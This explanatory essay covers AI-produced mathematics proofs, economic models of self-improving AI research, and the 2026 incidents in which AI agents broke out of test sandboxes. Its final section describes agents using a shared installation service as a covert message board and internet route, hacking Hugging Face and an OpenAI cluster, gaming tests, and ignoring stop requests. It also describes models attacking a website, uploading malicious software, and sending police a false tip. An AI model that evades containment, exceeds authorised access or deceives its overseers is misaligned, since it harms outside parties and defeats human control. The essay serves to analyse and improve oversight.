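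The sealed centre has one clear advantage over the economy of robots and copied workers, because nothing it proposes happens unless people carry it out. As long as people can stop reading its output without serious harm, it fails the control test. It could pass later if hospitals, power companies and armies came to depend on designs that no human understood. People could still switch the centre off, but they could not then repair or replace much of what they relied on. An air gap would not prevent this, because the dependence would grow through the text that people deliberately let out.

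The danger is smallest where checking an answer takes far less effort than finding it. Mathematics is the clearest example. Nearly all of the work is thought, and an ordinary computer program can check every step of a proof written in a sufficiently formal language.

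## The mathematics papers of an unreleased OpenAI model

In September and October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematical results but kept the model that produced them in-house, an arrangement much like that of the sealed research centre. OpenAI verified many of the results with Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs written in its own formal language.

### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

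The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, which would be a singularity in the same mathematical sense as the one in von Foerster's formula. The question is one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims that such a flow exists. In the paper's example, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets off a vortex that spirals inward, narrowing and speeding up without limit while its energy stays finite.

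OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents settled a related question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result and passed the best ideas from one group to another. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model that OpenAI had already released, took another 17 hours to produce and verify a Lean version.

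The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, so they had the published literature without a live connection. OpenAI says it applied its usual "monitoring and isolation" but does not describe the isolation, which could mean anything from a sandbox to an air gap. When it announced the October papers, OpenAI did not mention tools or network access.

OpenAI kept training this model during the effort and switched the agents to a newer version when one was ready, whereas the models in the sealed centre have frozen weights. The agents did not modify themselves, but the proof still doesn't clearly show what a model with fixed weights can do.

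Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had been working on the same family of problems. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the proof, although the proof follows a similar method. OpenAI maintains that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Isolating the agents could not settle this dispute, because any such data would have reached the model through training.

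### What the 722 manuscripts claim

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts by the same model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that an average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. At that rate, a single session running continuously would produce 372 results in less than seven weeks, excluding time spent on problems it failed to solve.

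Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating the claim as unverified until people can use the model and replicate the results.

About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, roughly 216 main results have none. Coverage is only a little better for famous problems. Xie (2026) surveyed 38 prominent families in *What the Machine Invented*, of which the initial survey labelled 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result. The survey did not include running any of the Lean code.

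| Claim | Lean proof, according to Xie |
|---|---|
| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 steps | Yes |
| Fractions approximate π no better than they approximate almost any other number | Yes |
| Even rough solutions to a certain kind of constraint puzzle are hard to compute (the Unique Games Conjecture) | Yes |
| In four dimensions, a set that contains a needle pointing in every direction has dimension four (the Kakeya conjecture) | No |
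| No program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions | No |

OpenAI presented the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors. It withdrew three of them the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae, however, credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean would have rejected an argument that depended on a wrong sign.

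### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

A valid Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but the accompanying paper can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1 because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model found the right factorisation and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

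Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker statement. Elsewhere the two versions reach different estimates by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore probably holds, but the Lean check does not verify the written explanation that mathematicians have been trying to follow.

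Lean also cannot check whether a theorem fits its authors' description of it. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month before releasing it. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a post on his blog, the physicist and mathematician Peter Woit wrote that the committee's assessments mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the prose, and that its assessments of the material beyond pure Yang–Mills theory were highly incomplete.

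Woit objected mostly to OpenAI's interpretation of the results. The company had called one construction "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of known particles. Woit replied that the construction had no Higgs field, which gives particles mass in that model, so it had nothing to do with the Standard Model. He is a harsh critic who called the whole announcement a publicity stunt, but a physicist, not a proof assistant, has to decide whether he is right on this point.

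### From proving to reading

Mathematicians had examined only part of the material by the end of November. Their findings suggest that errors are common but mostly repairable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an automated refereeing tool, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. Sutherland expects most of the October papers to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

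Asking the same company's models to check one another is less reliable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes another case, in which GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof of a conjecture in geometric representation theory after OSVerify had found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding system, found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. These cases were selected, so they can't be used to estimate a general error rate, but they support the worry that copies of a model reviewing a sealed centre's reports would miss the same mistakes.

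Some papers are also hard for experts to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to follow the solution to one of his favourite problems, and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, according to Infobae.

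Checking a proof now takes much longer than finding one. The agents needed 88 hours for Navier–Stokes, and four weeks passed before Hansen's group showed that the paper and the Lean code did not match. The Clay Institute describes the problem only as apparently solved, and its rules require a long evaluation, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. By Amdahl's law, the time spent checking limits how much faster any one result can be completed. If finding a proof used to take a year and checking it a month, finding it instantly would make the whole process 13 times as fast.

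The number of papers that specialists can read limits the field as a whole. If each manuscript takes one referee a month, 722 manuscripts require about 60 years of work. Mathematicians could manage that once if the whole profession shared the work evenly, but often only a few people can judge a particular paper. OpenAI could also produce another collection like this long before mathematicians finished reviewing the first.

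Formalisation removes part of this work because Lean checks every step of the proof, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement says what the paper claims. The slow step is then understanding the proof well enough to use its ideas, and AI can help with that too. Xie had AI read each family separately to pick out new methods from manuscripts that sometimes run to 200 pages. Xie reports using one lemma, from a result about circuits with three layers of logic gates, to obtain a result for every fixed number of layers, with the proof to follow in a separate paper. Mathematicians can therefore start reusing such work within weeks, before anyone has refereed it.

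So for results with Lean proofs whose formal statements match the claimed results, the bottleneck has moved from proving to reading. For the other results, people still have to check whether the model has proved them.

### Theorems and enzymes

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. Biology has no equivalent of Lean for checking such results. A model can propose what an enzyme does by comparing genetic sequences or reading papers, but researchers have to make the protein and test it in a laboratory.

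Researchers in Copenhagen disputed the credit. Such disputes matter for forecasts of AI progress because, if people had already done most of the work behind a discovery, the time the AI took is weak evidence of how fast it could make the next one without them.

Even a correct theorem may have little practical effect. Real fluids consist of molecules and can't move infinitely fast, so the Navier–Stokes equations stop describing them before the solution reaches its singularity. In Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, Gregory Eyink, a mathematician who studies turbulence, said the solution would have no significant practical implications. The matrix result looks more useful, since computers multiply matrices constantly, but its proof doesn't supply a method for multiplying them.

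The releases could pass the speed test within pure mathematics. People rarely settle more than a few famous open problems in a year, and the model may have settled dozens in weeks. But neither technology as a whole nor world output has accelerated tenfold. Mathematics is the best case for the sealed centre because it needs almost no experiments. Medicine and engineering still need trials, prototypes and factories, so the same model would probably speed them up much less.

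The episode fails the control test because OpenAI chose the problems, directed the agents and could have stopped them, and mathematicians remain free to reject or ignore the papers. But mathematicians had little influence over the company. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned on 11 September that AI companies were harming the field by treating its problems as benchmarks, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts less than four weeks later.

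Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, warned that even a rumour about someone's project can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve the problem first (quoted in Willison, 2026). He worried that mathematicians might therefore stop sharing promising ideas, which would damage a long tradition of open science. Isolating the model would not remove the incentive to keep ideas secret, since a company needs only to hear which problem to attack and can publish the proof without releasing the model.

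## AI research automated inside closed laboratories

OpenAI had to publish its mathematical results before anyone else could use them, but a laboratory that finds a better way to train AI can keep the method secret and use it to train its own next model. That model may then find an even better method. In principle, an intelligence explosion could happen without any data leaving the building. How realistic this is depends on how much of AI development can be done inside one building, and on whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner.

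### The loop that fits in a data centre

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill described three loops in their essay for the research organisation Forethought. In the software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, produces better data or gets more out of a finished model, and the improved AI can then do more of the same work. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same factories make faster chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials, build more factories and run them.

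| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Delay in each round | Chance of accelerating on its own | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | 65% | Million-fold |
| Chip production | All labour in making chips | Years to build factories | 80% | 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

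The chances are rough guesses about what would happen once AI did all the work in the second column, if no law or war interfered. The estimates of the room for improvement are just as uncertain. The trillion-fold figure assumes that the first human-level AI will need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does, and that software could then become another ten million times more efficient.

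Only the software loop can run entirely inside one building, because better chips have to come from factories outside. It is also the fastest of the three loops and, by these guesses, the most likely to slow down again. In one of the essay's scenarios, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and then stalls, and further acceleration has to wait for hardware, which a sealed laboratory without deliveries would never receive.

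A closed laboratory could run a very large workforce of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it does not cover how many experiments these AI researchers could carry out.

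### What the laboratories report

The most quoted evidence that the software loop has started is Anthropic's index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude does. Its scale runs from AL0, for no AI involvement, to AL5, for no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

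Anthropic built the index from internal records such as staff chat messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company is therefore assessing its own work, using material that outsiders can't see. Even an accurate index would measure how work is divided between people and AI, not how quickly AI improves. If Claude took over a quarter of the tasks but people still waited just as long for chips to run their experiments, the index would rise but progress would not speed up.

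OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, however, and may produce much less than eight hours of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

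People still direct most of this work. In the latest six months OpenAI analysed, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than ever before, but they also had more computing power, so the increase can't all be attributed to the agents. The company expects overall progress to lag behind these measures.

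Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the news site The Decoder pointed out that the real gain in productivity is unclear. A controlled study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower.

Research judgement may be a better measure of AI's progress in automating AI research than coding, since many researchers assume that choosing what to try next is the task that resists automation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of Claude's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. These results also come from the company that sells the model.

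### When the loop can keep itself going

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, set out to calculate how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. Holding those inputs fixed matters because companies have added people and chips every year, which would have produced fast progress even without a loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone notices an acceleration.

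Their condition for such an acceleration is

(g_A / g_R) × ε_RC × ε_CA > 1

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can reach the same capability with half the computation. R is research effort, which combines human researchers, AI researchers and the chips they use for experiments. C is the capability of the models. The first factor divides the yearly growth of A by that of R, so it measures how much algorithms improve for a given growth in research effort. The elasticity ε_RC is the percentage by which research effort rises when capability rises by 1%, and ε_CA is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.

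Public estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which makes the first factor 1. For capability, the group used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and defined C as the exponential of that score. Past models then give a value of about 6.5 for ε_CA. This means one more point on the index takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency and, because the first factor is 1, about 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better doesn't supply that extra effort itself, progress slows unless the company brings in more people or chips.

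The group then roughly estimated how much AI has contributed so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

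Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold gain an overestimate. Technical workers in a 2026 survey they cite reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Speeding up engineers also raises total research effort by a smaller factor, because research needs chips as well as labour.

But the 9% is an average over a year or more in which the tools changed enormously. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, AI would have been adding 19% per point by the end, which is above the threshold. The group agrees that the return is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, two of the nine call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

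Their paper suggests another way to estimate what AI adds, based on how laboratories spend money. A company that buys its inputs sensibly will spend most on whatever contributes most, so the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute. According to rather old data, one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies. For that point to raise total research effort by 15%, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI. No laboratory publishes this share. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, which means that share must have started at 1% or less.

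Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only briefly, because Amdahl's law also applies to training. If training needs two processes that use equal amounts of computation and AI can improve only one of them, the total computation can fall by no more than half. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it can check its own results with little computation, such as in making a model run faster on given chips. It may help less with a new model architecture, which a laboratory has to train to find out whether it works.

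### If AI did all of the research

The 15% threshold applies to a loop in which people still do much of the work. Chan and colleagues consider the case where AI does all of it, so that every improvement in software produces a proportionate increase in the research workforce. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research labour. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below.

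Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r for three areas of AI research, and their central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Their 90% intervals start at 0.38, 0.73 and 1.07, so only one of the three excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Davidson and another colleague estimated 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. All such estimates come from years when computing power grew very fast, so some of the gains they attribute to software may have come from more chips. But most of them leave out improvements made after the main training, and including those would raise r.

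With Ho and Whitfill's averages, software quality A follows

dA/dt = c·A^1.39

This is the same kind of equation as the one behind von Foerster's population curve, with an ε of 0.39 instead of about 1. Each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, as recent progress suggests, nine doublings take about 17 months and give Chan and colleagues' tenfold speed-up.

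The same equation reaches infinity only about two months later, which is a reason not to trust it that far. The delay in each round becomes a problem even sooner. By the ninth doubling, software would have to improve twofold in about two weeks, while a large training run now takes three months or more. Researchers could improve the same model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, or find ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far this can go. Ord showed in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth reaches infinity only if the time each round takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

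The result also depends on small differences in r, the return to research. If r is 1, as Cunningham and colleagues found, rather than the values Ho and Whitfill estimated, full automation gives steady progress without acceleration. The two groups measure research effort differently, so their estimates are not strictly comparable, but neither dataset is good enough to distinguish 1 from 1.2. In 2025, before most of the recent automation, experts gave a 20% chance that the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong records gave 8%.

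### Whether experiments need too many chips

Models of full automation usually leave out chips, which may be their most serious omission. An AI researcher has to train a model to test an idea for a better algorithm. By one estimate, only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. Twenty million AI researchers in a closed laboratory would have to share the same machines for their experiments.

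How much this matters depends on how easily thought can replace experiments. Suppose labour makes up a third of research costs and keeps that share as it becomes abundant. Multiplying labour by 100 then multiplies research effort by 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The one-third share is roughly what one study found for the cost of training models. The gain could be far larger if careful thought can replace most experiments, but extra labour adds nothing if each experiment needs a fixed amount of labour and can't use more.

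Those who expect a bottleneck argue that small experiments reveal little about what works in the largest models. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest a software explosion is impossible. Better algorithms don't remove the problem. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for ten experiments a month, each at a tenth of the scale of its best model. An algorithm that is twice as efficient halves the compute each experiment needs, but it also doubles the effective scale of the best model. An experiment at a tenth of that new scale needs as much compute as before, so the laboratory can still run only ten a month.

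The other side replies that researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and that AI could improve these predictions, choose experiments more carefully, or look for ideas that don't need experiments. The evidence so far can't settle the question. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily laboratories substitute labour for computing when the relative prices of the two change. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, describe the findings as inconclusive.

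A related dispute concerns where past software progress came from. A study by Hans Gundlach and others found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year in the largest models but only 1.5 a year in small ones. Some of the best algorithms may therefore be useful only to a laboratory with ever more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

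C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power for training and min(A, T) is whichever of A and T is smaller. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to a million leaves it at 100. In a sealed building with a fixed number of chips, a software explosion would run into that ceiling.

But the algorithms researchers have found may suit large models only because researchers expected to have more chips every year and didn't look for other kinds. An AI that could never get more chips would have a reason to search for methods that don't need more. Historical data can't show whether such methods exist.

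Laboratories could test how computing and AI labour affect research progress rather than wait to find out. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. If that isn't practical, somebody could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

### OpenAI's restrictions in the summer of 2026

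OpenAI has published a little evidence on what happens when a laboratory restricts its own research. After its agents broke out of their test environments in July, it shut down a service that training depended on, then restored it under tighter rules. The amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell sharply while teams adapted their work. The company also paused this training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release.

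On 7 August, early signs that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities led to a further rule that researchers could run the model only in more secure environments. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

Those percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of that computing, and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI reports that some researchers had found other uses for the chips. The figures cover a single week and only the reinforcement learning that the company analysed, so they don't show whether research slowed. Work on weaker models may be less valuable, but a rule that applies to one model evidently leaves a laboratory free to carry on with the others.

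### Cutting the network and capping the chips

A network cut would not stop the software loop, because almost everything it needs can stay on site. Staff would lose outside services and might work more slowly for a while, as OpenAI's staff did under the tighter rules. But the weights would be harder to steal, and an AI could not rent more hardware elsewhere.

Isolating advanced AI could slow the growth of hardware if it also prevented the company from selling access to its models. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. But investors currently pay for much of what the laboratories spend, so a secretive company could keep buying chips as long as its investors were willing to wait for returns.

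Isolation would also affect what kind of intelligence the loop produced. AI can generate its own training data in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. In biology it needs results from real laboratories. A sealed centre might therefore produce systems far beyond any human at designing algorithms but not much better than today's at medicine. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Such an acceleration would not pass the speed test until something useful left the centre, even if AI progress inside had become ten times as fast.

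The control test could become relevant while the AI is still confined to the laboratory. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems with aims of their own could "poison" the development of their successors, for instance by slipping something into the training data. The company would then release the successor itself, so an air gap would not stop it. Detecting the tampering takes people who understand the research, and as AI does more of that research, they get less practice and fewer chances to notice problems. In August, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents working at any one time. Its automatic monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer review, and a person sees about 50 of them.

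A cap on computing power would affect the loop more directly, because it would limit how many AI researchers can run, how many experiments they can do and how large a model they can train. It would also block both chip loops and stop laboratories from spending revenue on more hardware. Its effect on software progress depends on whether experiments need ever more chips, which is disputed. If they do, a fixed cap would soon slow research down. If they don't, the loop could accelerate on the chips a laboratory already has, so the cap would be weakest where a software explosion is most likely.

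To hold capability steady in that case, a government would have to keep lowering the cap. As long as algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the permitted number of chips would have to fall to a third after one year and to about 4% after three. A faster loop would require steeper cuts. The limit would have to cover all of a laboratory's chips, since OpenAI moved its chips to other models within a week. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Either measure would act on the loop directly, but inspectors would need to see what was running inside the building.

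## The 2026 breaches and OpenAI's move to offline training

Cutting off an AI's network access protects outsiders only while the isolation holds. It failed several times in 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems from tests and training runs that should have been offline. None of the models had to modify itself or design a successor to get out, so containment can evidently fail without an intelligence explosion. By late October, OpenAI had stopped giving its most capable models live internet access during training.

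### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 problems called ExploitGym. To solve one, an agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. METR, which investigated independently with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data that developers share. The models also hacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

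OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the trouble had started during training two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in a shared service that the sandboxes used to install software. Others found it and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May an agent had also reached the internet through the service. The agents' heavy use brought it down on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. One OpenAI team had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with the outage did not know how much it mattered. They let the hacking tests resume, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and another way to reach the internet.

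Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, similar in scale to its GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents rarely gave up, even on problems that may have had no solution. ExploitGym included 198 problems that no OpenAI model had solved. These were fewer than a quarter of the total but 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board. Some agents searched other companies' systems for answers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

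The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most of them already had the hidden answer, which they had worked out from material online. They had also read that the test checked whether a solver used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such check, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, looking for something that would satisfy it.

The agents divided up the work, some looking for weaknesses and others for passwords. Each discovery on the board gave the other agents more access, which led to further discoveries. This feedback loop increased the agents' access but not their intelligence, because an evaluation does not change a model's weights. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorised messages had already become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced the cheating.

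The agents did not all follow one plan. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to stop. One recognised that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board and refused to join in, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data, but the refusals did not stop the attack.

### Software rules on shared machines

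The sandboxes were virtual computers in the cloud, which are programs that behave like separate machines. Press reports often said that the models had escaped from an isolated environment, which suggests physical separation, but many virtual computers can run on the same hardware and use the same network. Software rules determined what each sandbox could connect to. One permitted connection was to the installation service, which had its own internet connection for downloading software. The agents therefore had a path to the outside world that only software restricted.

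An air gap has no such path, so the incident is poor evidence about how well air gaps work. It does show that a rule against internet access can fail through any service the agents can reach, including ones that nobody thinks of as part of the barrier. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in the installation service, even though OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand.

An air gap around the whole site would have protected Hugging Face but not OpenAI. On 19 July the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and they would not have needed the internet to do so if the cluster had been inside the same air gap. Isolating agents from the laboratory's own systems is a separate task from isolating them from outsiders, and it becomes more important as laboratories let AI do more of their research.

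A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. The company began stopping the tests that day, linked them to the Hugging Face breach the next day and locked away the research model's weights. People could have stopped the agents at any time, so the incident fails the control test, but for most of two months those with the authority to intervene did not know they needed to.

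Better monitoring would probably have shortened the delay. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read the reasoning its models write out, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company had also run the tests without the protections it gives its customers. In a later experiment, adding the standard instructions and software of its ChatGPT service could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. These estimates are OpenAI's own, and it improved its monitors knowing exactly what had happened, so a different kind of attack might be harder to detect.

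### Anthropic's connected tests

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own hacking tests. That same day, it found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. It reported a fourth on 9 September.

The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude therefore did not break through a barrier in any of these cases. An outside partner had built all four tests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software written in the Python programming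 language.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately allowed to use the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and took a series of unauthorised actions there. Since the test involved no isolation, the failure was that the model did not respect the limits of its task.

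Anthropic then looked beyond hacking tests and found milder cases, which it reported on 9 October. Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool and used a flaw in the server to finish its calculations. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model had been filling in forms on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions did not forbid submitting them. The police system flagged the message as spam, so it never reached investigators. The tip arrived on 18 July, but Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

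Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own policy. It will keep the restriction until it can show that its safeguards are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It also dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. Anthropic reported that its new tools for blocking dangerous actions stopped all the known cases in tests. That result is encouraging, but like OpenAI's estimate, it shows how the tools handle incidents that people already understand.

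### A stored web in place of the live one

OpenAI first responded in August by pausing training and tightening its rules. By September it had removed live internet access from the training of all its frontier models and built what it calls an "offline world". Models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there, but they use a stored copy of the web. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces the company's account.

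This arrangement failed on 20 September, when a model in training found a mistake in the network settings and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI paused frontier training again, strengthened its barriers and resumed on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that frontier training would continue without live internet access.

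OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the new layers of barriers. Each model works in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and a further perimeter cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. Agents can use browsers and programming tools, but they may communicate only with approved agents through approved channels. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* quotes OpenAI's requirement that the boundary must hold even when agents make "sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it".

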